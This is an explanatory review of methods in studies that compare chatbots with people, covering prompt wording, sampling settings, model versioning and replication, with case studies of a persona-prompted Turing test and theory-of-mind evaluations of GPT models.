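# Prompt Wording, Sampling and Model Changes in Studies That Compare Chatbots with People

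## How a chatbot is made to act as a participant

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and release it to the public as a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Researchers have given chatbots many of the tasks they give people, including personality questionnaires, opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and medical cases. A human comparison study compares a model's answers with those of human participants on the same task.

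Psychologists and pollsters have debated methods for studying people for generations, but the methods for using a chatbot as a participant are newer and involve decisions with no human counterpart. Researchers write the text that goes to the model, choose a setting for randomness, write a rule that turns the reply into a number, and use whichever version of the model the company is running at the time. A configuration is one full combination of model version, prompt, sampling settings and output processing, and a result from one configuration may not hold in another.

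### From a questionnaire item to a score

One item on a personality questionnaire might be "I am the life of the party", with five options from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). A human participant reads it on a screen, recalls a party or two, and clicks the fourth option, which the survey software stores as a 4. The participant has already answered the items above it and will answer this one once.

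A model receives only text, which a researcher has to write. The prompt is all the text sent to the model for one answer. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives a simple example. It starts with "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire", requires a single whole number as the reply, and then gives the questionnaire's instructions, the response scale and the item. It ends with "Your response:", which a digit would naturally follow.

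Other wordings are possible, and *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) lists several instructions adapted from earlier work. In one, the model must rate how much the statement applies to "you" without adding any other text, and is told "Don't overthink it." Another gives an example about liking to spend time with others, then has the model choose the option that best fits "your personality". A third is about how accurately the statement describes "you". These differences would probably matter little to most human respondents, but they can change a model's answers. Researchers call such a change prompt sensitivity, whether it comes from wording, order or format.

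Many models accept a prompt in two parts, a system prompt containing standing instructions, followed by the user's text. A researcher can leave the system prompt empty or use it to give the model a character. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) uses it to tell the model to role-play a specific person, and supplies twenty personality statements with the answers filled in ("You have frequent mood swings: Agree"). The items under study come next and test how well the model can guess the described person's answers, whereas without the system prompt they would measure the model's default manner.

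Researchers also decide how much of the questionnaire goes into one prompt. *MindShift* (2025) sent each statement separately, without the earlier ones, so that no answer could influence the next. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) put the whole questionnaire into the prompt. Sending items separately gives cleaner data about each one, but including the whole questionnaire is closer to what people experience, since they remember their earlier answers and often try to be consistent.

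The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026), which describes software for inspecting this process, shows one such draw. OpenAI's GPT-4o was partway through an answer about the novelist Italo Calvino and had just written that he gave a lecture in Turin. The probabilities for the next token were 49.27% for "and", 37.19% for a full stop, 8.17% for "as", and little for anything else. The model drew "and", so the sentence continued. More than a third of the time, it would have drawn the full stop instead, and the rest of the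 answer would have followed from different text.

For the party item the tokens that matter are the digits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's raw scores are 2 for the answer "4", 1 for "3" and 0 for "2", and that "1" and "5" are so unlikely that they can drop out. The formula that converts raw scores into probabilities contains a setting called temperature, written *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

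Here *z_i* is the raw score of option *i*, *p_i* is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options. At *T* = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the answer "4" gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Setting *T* = 0.5 doubles every raw score before the exponential is taken, which makes "4" more likely. Setting *T* = 2 halves the raw scores, which brings the probabilities closer together.

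| Temperature | Answer "4" | Answer "3" | Answer "2" | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 3.85 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 3.58 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 3.32 |

Temperature does not change the ranking of the options, but it changes the average score as well as the variety of answers. Raising it from *T* = 0.5 to *T* = 2 lowers the item's average by half a point on a five-point scale, with the same model and wording. The average falls in this example because the alternatives to the most likely answer are all lower on the scale. If they were all higher, raising the temperature would raise the average.

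At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention software always picks the most probable token, and the item scores exactly 4. Berry describes this setting as deterministic. That is true in principle, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that commercial services do not offer fully deterministic generation, even where they let users adjust the sampling.

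Three other settings appear in methods sections. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, "4" and "3" together reach 91% at *T* = 1, so setting *p* = 0.9 excludes "2". A seed is the starting number for the random-number generator, and the same seed should give the same draws if everything else is unchanged. Reasoning effort, as Anthropic defines it, controls how many tokens the model uses for a response. In recent models, many of those tokens are reasoning produced before the visible answer.

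Researchers are losing the ability to set temperature on the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the option of seeing token probabilities from every request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p. A researcher therefore cannot repeat an older study "at temperature 0" on these models. The setting to watch is now effort, and its default differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" and Claude Fable 5.2 to "high". If a researcher swaps one for the other without setting the effort, no error message appears, but the comparison between the models also becomes a comparison between effort levels.

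A run is one independent answer to one prompt. Because answers involve random draws, it is hard to judge the effect of a change in wording from a single run. Berry sent an identical prompt to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, and the answers shared on average 42.4% of their words. Small changes to the prompt, such as adding "please" or a full stop, produced answers that shared 37.8% of their words with the answer to the original wording. Going by these figures, most of the apparent effect of the rewording would have appeared if the original prompt had been sent again.

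The last step is to parse the model's reply, that is, to extract an answer from the text and turn it into a score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) put each item to a model in 30 runs at temperature 1.0. A script searched each reply for the last answer in JSON, a simple format for structured data. If it found none and the reply was longer than 500 characters, the reply counted as a parse error, except for reasoning models, whose replies are legitimately long. For reverse-keyed items, such as "I don't talk a lot", where agreement indicates less extraversion, the script subtracted the raw score from 6. The model's score on an item was the average across its replies, excluding parse errors.

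With the invented probabilities at *T* = 1, the average of thirty runs would have a standard error of about 0.12. More runs would reduce that error, but they would still come from the same configuration and would not be a sample of people.

Parsing can change a study's result. *MindShift* let the model generate only three new tokens per item, at temperature 0. That is enough for a digit, but a reply that began with a remark about being an AI would end before reaching one. Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model declines to rate its behaviour at parties in ten runs out of thirty and the script discards those ten, the published average describes only the other twenty.

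Where a company reveals token probabilities, researchers can skip the random draw. For seven of its 25 models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also multiplied each response option by its probability and added up the products. In the worked example, this directly gives 3.58, the value that the average of repeated runs at *T* = 1 would approach. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) departs further from the procedure used with people. It presents realistic situations with possible replies, each labelled for the trait it expresses, and measures how probable the model makes each reply. It argues that a model's descriptions of itself change with minor changes of instruction, while probability measurements are more stable. The comparison with people is looser, however, because human participants don't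 answer questionnaires in probabilities.

### The product, the programming interface and the name of the model

A researcher can use a model through its chat product, the website or app that ordinary users open. A researcher can also use a programming interface (API), which lets a script send prompts and collect replies. With the API, the researcher specifies the model, writes the system prompt, and adjusts any settings the company still allows.

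The chat product adds other components to the language model. Michaelov and colleagues list system prompts, filters, web search, stored knowledge and adaptation to the user's earlier conversations among the possible ones. Most are undocumented, so it is hard to attribute any answer to the language model itself. With the party item, a hidden instruction about tone may precede the question, and the researcher's earlier chats may influence the reply.

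OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* illustrate how often ChatGPT's models and settings change. On 10 January 2026 the company lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly reduced the "Extended" setting too, an error it corrected on 4 February. Anyone who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" in late January therefore used a setting that OpenAI had not intended to offer. On 22 January the company changed the personality instructions in the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT. The model can also change within a conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had selected. Items from a depression questionnaire might well trigger such a switch.

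The programming interface removes much of this, but not all. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its probabilities, stay fixed for a given identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and they occasionally alter its behaviour slightly. Researchers can control the whole arrangement only with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, store and run again. Even then, as Michaelov and colleagues note, hardware and software versions can affect the output.

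A version identifier is the dated name of one release, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the release of 13 June 2023. The undated name gpt-3.5-turbo was moved from one release to another. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), reproduces the company's documentation from that autumn, according to which the undated name pointed to the June release and would point to a November release, 1106, from 11 December. A study that names only "gpt-3.5-turbo" and collected its answers that December may combine answers from two models. Anthropic used to move its undated names in the same way, typically within a week of a new release according to *The next generation of Claude Models*, and recommended specific versions for anything beyond experimentation.

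A model name without a date may identify one fixed release, or it may be a pointer that the company can redirect to another release. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer, but since the Claude 4.6 generation, the company's undated identifiers, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have each stood for one fixed release. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is a pointer to the model gpt-5.6-sol. Because the two kinds of name can look alike, readers of a methods section need the company's naming rules for that model and the dates on which the researchers collected the answers.

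### What a study claims, and what it takes to check it

How much of this a researcher must specify depends on the claim. Suppose a chatbot names the right disease for a difficult case. A modest claim is that this model can do so. A stronger claim is that it typically does so, at some stated rate across similar cases and reasonable prompts. An even stronger claim is that language models in general do so, including other companies' systems and those not yet built. A headline such as "AI diagnoses rare diseases" fits all three claims, and readers tend to assume the strongest.

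To replicate the claim that a model can do something, another researcher needs only one configuration in which the model does it again. A failure with a different prompt doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is not that every prompt works. The main dangers are that the model may have succeeded by guessing, which is right half the time when there are two options, or that its training text may have contained the test and its answers. Michaelov and colleagues call this kind of result an existence proof, and they consider closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's service, good enough for producing one.

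A claim about what a model typically does needs a stricter test, with the same version, fresh runs, and prompts that the first team did not hand-pick. The rate should be close to the original, and here a failure under a sensible rewording does count against the claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose only in principle. They say the company would have to let researchers specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that outsiders could trust, and they knew of no provider that did all this. Anthropic's fixed identifiers meet the first condition, but every version also has a retirement schedule, and nobody can run new prompts on a version once it is gone.

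A claim about language models in general needs to be tested on other models, since running the original model again adds little. Some questionnaire studies have tested many models. *MindShift*, for example, collected answers from 41. It is less clear how strongly such a number supports a general claim, because models from one company share methods and models from different companies share much of their training text. The 41 models may therefore provide much less information than 41 unrelated systems would.

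Reproducing an analysis means applying the original scoring and statistics to the original data, in this case the saved outputs, and getting the same numbers. Replicating a finding means gathering new data and reaching the same conclusion. An analysis may reproduce exactly even if the finding fails to replicate. Language models add a case in between. Someone who downloads the open-weight model a study used, copies the prompt and always takes the most probable token may get the original outputs word for word. This confirms that the outputs were recorded accurately but adds almost no evidence for the finding, because it only duplicates the original data.

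Psychologists have long known that findings can mislead badly when researchers don't report the choices behind them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) reported a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates, after a statistical adjustment for their fathers' ages, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .040). Since a song cannot change anyone's age, the result came from ordinary freedom in collecting and analysing data. The psychologists measured the effect of such freedom by simulating 15,000 samples with no real effect. A test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. On its own, choosing between two outcome measures raised this rate to 9.5%,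 adding ten participants per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four got a false positive in 60.7% of samples. Their remedy was for researchers to report every measure, condition and exclusion.

A study that compares chatbots with people has all of those freedoms, and its researchers also choose the prompt, the temperature or effort level, the parsing rule and the model. Alternatives are also much easier to try. Recruiting another group of people takes money and weeks, while testing another prompt takes a few seconds, and nobody else sees the prompts that a researcher discards. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reports testing several prompts on its models and keeping the one with the fewest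 refusals and the most valid replies, without looking at the psychological scores. This rules out the worst kind of selection, which is choosing a prompt for the scores it produces. But a prompt that reduces refusals could still change how the model describes itself, and only the scores under the rejected prompts could show whether it did.

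## The Turing test: one model, two prompts, opposite results

One well-known human comparison study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), did publish its scores under two prompts, and the results were opposite. The study had modern chatbots play a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is the person. If interrogators can't do this reliably, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen released a preprint in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the article in May 2026.

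### The games and the results

The first participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both chats on a split screen and had up to five minutes before choosing which witness was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

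Many earlier studies used a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. The three-party version is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one witness is artificial. The percentages also mean different things, because a trusting interrogator can call every witness human in a two-party test but has to choose between the machine and a real person in a three-party test. Jones and Bergen call the share of votes that pick the machine as the human its win rate, which would be 50% if interrogators guessed at random.

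They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's open-weight LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two system prompts, one that gave the model a persona (a character to play) and one that did not. For comparison, they added GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators could not spot even ELIZA, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean little.

| System | Prompt | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
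|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more than half the time in both groups. Without it, the students picked out the real person in 72% of games, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

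The contrast is less clear among the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen count a model as indistinguishable from people if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) against Prolific workers, which is not significantly below half (p = .09). By that rule it passed with them and failed with the students, and Jones and Bergen conclude only that it did not pass "robustly". However, the rule is easier to pass with a small sample. The persona version played 147 games with Prolific workers, and a 42% win rate over that many games would have been significantly below half. The size of the prompt's effect is better evidence than the pass or fail. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, put it at 33.4 percentage points for the Prolific workers and 41.5 for the students.

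### What was in the persona prompt

The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt described a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is introverted and a bit nerdy, doesn't know much, and isn't trying very hard to seem human. It told the model to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, to keep most replies under five words, and to use slang such as "fr" and "ngl" in moderation.

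Giunti and Garavaglia count 187 words in the persona prompt and 21 in the plain one, and write that the model received only those 21 words. But according to Jones and Bergen, both versions also included background information, such as the rules of the game, a description of the chat window, recent news, and facts that participants would know, such as their pay. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the whole persona version, which is far longer than 187 words and includes the Super Bowl score, some hit songs, and spaces for a name, a city and the time. The notes on the chat window include advice to keep most messages under thirty characters. This is advice about style, so the persona and the background information are not clearly separate.

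The persona suits what interrogators pay attention to. Their most common reasons for their verdicts concerned the witness's style of language (27%), while only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. A chatbot's usual long, tidy answers would be a disadvantage in such a game. But the persona prompt changes age, attitude, knowledge, punctuation and length at once, and comparing two prompts can't separate the effects of these changes. The short replies may explain most of the difference in results, and the nerdy teenager persona very little. Testing that would require prompts that add the changes one at a time.

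Hager and colleagues found that the persona also misled other chatbots. They gave saved transcripts from the experiment to Claude Opus 4.6, which identified the human conversation in 96% of pairs when the AI witness had no persona and in 59% when it had one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is, did about equally well in both cases. The persona seems to have hidden the cues that people and chatbots notice while leaving statistical traces in the text. Because the new judges assessed the original conversations, these results don't show whether the persona would work as well in new games.

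### How Jones and Bergen chose the prompt

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an exploratory study by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4's success rate in two-party games ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 49.7% with the best. Jones and Bergen had developed the best prompt by studying transcripts and verdicts, and it described a young person who used slang, wrote briefly and didn't take the game very seriously. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they made small changes to this prompt, and interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

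Another exploratory study, with five prompts and seven models, preceded the three-party experiment. The persona prompt did best among the prompts, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B did best among the models. These were used in the main experiment.

This is selection by score, which can badly inflate a result if the researcher then reports the winning score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 35 combinations of five prompts and seven models had a true win rate of 40%, and that each played 50 pilot games. Luck alone would raise the highest pilot win rate to about 55% on average, but that combination would win only around 40% of new games.

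Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by registering their hypotheses in advance and testing the chosen combinations in new games. The 73% is therefore a fair estimate of how GPT-4.5 does with this prompt against interrogators like these. But the prompt was the best of five, and one that somebody else wrote for the same purpose might do much worse.

### Comparisons that change more than one thing

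GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt had a win rate of 73%, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, which played only with the plain prompt. The 52-point gap therefore reflects a change of prompt as well as a change of model. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time, 15 points more than GPT-4o. Adding the persona raised its win rate by the other 37 points. Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-4o with the persona, and the gap might divide differently if the prompt were changed before the model.

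GPT-4o would probably have done better with a persona. In the conference version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the 2024 persona prompt in two-party games with undergraduates, who judged it human 77% of the time and real people 71%. Two-party and three-party percentages aren't directly comparable, but this result makes it hard to read 21% as a measure of GPT-4o's ability. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports the lower scores without a persona but also wrongly states that each language model had a persona prompt, so readers could easily think GPT-4o had played the same character and failed.

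*Who are you?* (2026) illustrates the importance of the prompt by contrasting GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% for the best GPT-4 prompt. The prompt is important, but those two results also differ in model and type of game. GPT-4.5's results with two different prompts, 73% and 36%, are much better evidence that the prompt matters.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen later had 205 Prolific workers play 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. GPT-5 with the persona won 59%, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so the fall from GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers to GPT-5's 59% may reflect the new model, the longer conversation or both. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, because the model, persona and source of participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance.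 No model played the longer game without the persona, so we don't know whether the prompt matters as much after fifteen minutes.

### Who or what passed?

The claim that GPT-4.5 *can* pass a five-minute Turing test has strong support. It passed with two groups of people, by more than the test required, and the hypotheses were fixed beforehand.

The results do not support the claim that the model typically passes. The plain prompt sensibly explained the task and gave useful background, but the students still usually spotted the machine. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their results may depend on this particular persona. They add that their earlier work suggests many prompts do fairly well, but that evidence is mixed. In the 2023 study, even the second-best GPT-4 prompt scored significantly below 50%. Newer models may be less sensitive to prompt wording, but only a test of many prompts could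 establish that.

The article's title refers to language models in the plural, though its abstract adds that they pass "when suitably prompted". Three models passed, all with essentially the same persona. Two of them were chosen because they performed best among seven in the pilot, so the results are poor evidence about language models in general.

Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona doesn't undermine the pass. They point out that every AI system depends on programming or instructions, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt, and Jones and Bergen think the conclusion would be much the same.

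This is a good defence of the claim about what the model can do, because a page of instructions can't foresee what an interrogator will ask, and GPT-4.5 had to produce a fitting reply each time. But the comparison with ELIZA also supports giving credit to the people who wrote the persona. When ELIZA fools someone, it is natural to give much of the credit to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program. The persona's writers had likewise worked out beforehand what a convincing person looks like in this game, and they had verdicts from earlier interrogators to learn from. The human witnesses had no such coaching. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen comes close to conceding the point, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

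So part of the success is due to whoever wrote the prompt. To estimate how much, researchers could have the model write its own persona from the rules of the game, then compare that persona's win rate with those of personas written by several people who had never seen the earlier transcripts. If the model's own persona won around 73% of games, the objection would be much weaker.

### What a replication would need

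Anyone repeating the experiment needs the full text of both prompts, including the background. Jones and Bergen provide the prompts in their supplement. The news in the version that Hager and colleagues reproduce ends in March 2025, so a model given that prompt today would have badly outdated news, but updating the news would change the prompt. According to the prompt, players learn the witnesses' identities after each game, but according to the article, participants received no feedback after each round. This small contradiction needs resolving because interrogators who learned the answers could have improved with practice.

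The model version is harder to match. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and the fifteen-minute games used the undated name "gpt-5-chat-latest", so a replicator would need to know when they took place to identify the version. The open-weight LLaMa-3.1-405B is the practical choice for a replication. The anonymised transcripts are also public, so others can check the reported win rates and study what the witnesses wrote.

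A replicator would also need to know how the prompt was chosen. "The best performer" doesn't specify how many pilot games each prompt played, whether Jones and Bergen revised any prompts during the pilot, or when they stopped looking for a better one. The pilot win rates of the other four prompts would be especially useful. If those prompts came close to the winner, GPT-4.5's success may not depend much on the wording of one prompt. If they did far worse, a replicator with a new persona should expect a win rate well below 73%.

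## Theory-of-mind tests: small changes to stories and questions

Only one of the two prompts in the Turing test experiment gave the model a persona. Much smaller changes, sometimes a single word, have reversed the results of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel.

Psychologists often test this ability in children with a false-belief task. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home, and the participant has to say where he will look for the cat. The right answer is the basket, because John doesn't know about the move. In another version, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

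The faux pas test uses stories in which someone causes offence by accident. In one, Jill hangs new curtains in her bedroom. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The participant answers several questions, including whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. According to the answer key, she didn't.

### Kosinski's results and the controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive OpenAI models. Davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, roughly the level of children aged three and a half. Davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, the level of six-year-olds. In this first round, davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%.

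A model could get these scores by always assuming that the character is wrong. On reviewers' advice, Kosinski rewrote the tasks and added true-belief controls, nearly identical stories in which the character should be right. In one control Sam opens the bag and looks inside, in another the label is correct, and in a third a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn. Each story also had a reversed version, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. That made eight stories per task with two questions each, and a model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to solve the task.

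The scores in the revised preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), were much lower. Davinci-002 solved 5% of the tasks. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with the rewritten stories, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. The journal PNAS published the final article under the same title in 2024. The article's abstract compares GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds.

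That comparison is loose because Kosinski didn't test any children, and the figures for them come from an analysis of 178 earlier studies that used other stories and, typically, more lenient scoring. The all-or-nothing rule also has a large effect. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, a model would need to answer about 90% of questions correctly to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. The gap between davinci-003 and GPT-4 looks much smaller when measured in questions than in tasks.

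### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first preprint. He altered the popcorn and cat stories in four ways each and gave them to davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, the strongest model Kosinski had tested by then. Each change should have altered the answer, or at least made the original one unreasonable. Ullman recorded the probability of each possible answer to two questions, one directly about what the character believed or thought and one indirect. The indirect questions were, for example, where John "will look for" the cat, or which snack Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag.

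| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability, direct question | Probability, indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% | 90% |
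| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | First container | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% | 54% |

The model answered the direct question wrong every time. The indirect question made the wrong answer less likely in all eight stories, and with the transparent bag the model switched to the right answer, popcorn, at 58%. Ullman had originally reported a failure there too. He later traced his mistake, as far as he could tell, to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag" in his prompt. With the extra space, chocolate became the more likely answer, at 53%.

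### Do a few failures outweigh many successes?

Ullman argued against simply averaging these failures with Kosinski's successes. A machine might answer 100 small multiplication problems correctly, such as 5 × 5, but fail completely on 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but the failure would suggest that it had memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Similarly, a model that understood beliefs should still answer correctly when the bag becomes transparent. Ullman also recommended strong initial scepticism, because people readily attribute minds to things that don't have them.

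Kosinski replied that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures is weak evidence of how often a model fails. A model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. Underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may similarly have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

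The regatta defence works for the transparent containers, but not for the phone call or for Mark, who should know where he put the cat. Kosinski's own controls also support much of Ullman's criticism of davinci-003, since they lowered the model's score by 40 percentage points. But as the reply correctly notes, eight stories don't give a failure rate, especially as Ullman didn't report every variant he tried. The failures he found are good evidence against a general ability to reason about beliefs, but they don't show much about how often the model succeeds on ordinary false-belief stories.

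The multiplication argument also depends on the assumption that people pass the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave variants of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. GPT models also did poorly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models did significantly worse than people on the variants, but they recommend measuring human performance wherever possible instead of assuming that it is perfect. An altered story may require a participant to follow more text or reason about physical objects, so a participant could fail it despite understanding minds.

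Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added a few words at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers to find out which step GPT-4 was getting wrong. Without these additions, GPT-4 chose correctly between two options in 20% of runs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, which suggests that the problem wasn't just that GPT-4 didn't know the word. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. When that phrase was changed so that she recognised what was written on the label, the score was only 27%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra length.

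The model apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Understanding that people know what they see is surely part of theory of mind, though one could also call it common sense. The sentence that produced the 90% also comes close to stating the answer.

This experiment used gpt-4-0613, and Kosinski's GPT-4 also dated from June 2023. In Kosinski's controls, where the character opens the container and looks inside, GPT-4 did well enough to solve 90% of the label tasks. Opening a bag and seeing through it are both reasonable ways to give Sam a true belief, but a researcher who used only one of them would have reached a very different conclusion about GPT-4 depending on which they chose.

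Even a model that passed every variant might not be reasoning about beliefs in particular. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked for further controls to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components inside the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, whether the representation is a person's belief or an outdated photograph. They leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

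### The faux pas test and the word "likely"

Strachan and colleagues used the altered false-belief stories in a side experiment. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open-weight LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five tests. Including the follow-ups, 1,907 people took part. The researchers ran each test in 15 separate chats per model and gave it to about 50 people. Their statistical tests treated each chat like a participant, although all 15 chats with a model used the same configuration. They used the GPT models through the ChatGPT website in April 2023, so OpenAI controlled the settings. They also wrote new stories for the four tests that were already public, in case the published ones were in the models' training data.

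| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hints and indirect requests | Above people | No significant difference | Below |
| Strange stories, about misdirection and other complex motives | Above people | No significant difference | Below |
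| Faux pas | Below people | Far below | Above |

Oddly, the weakest model overall beat both the people and GPT-4 on the faux pas test. The GPT models correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, they usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, which was wrong according to the answer key. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

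GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, considered several possibilities without being able to rank them, or ranked them but avoided committing to one. To separate these explanations, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time, and GPT-3.5 also improved, missing about 9% of items. The original question had partly measured how readily the models guessed. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements made the models cautious. "Unclear" is also a defensible answer, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

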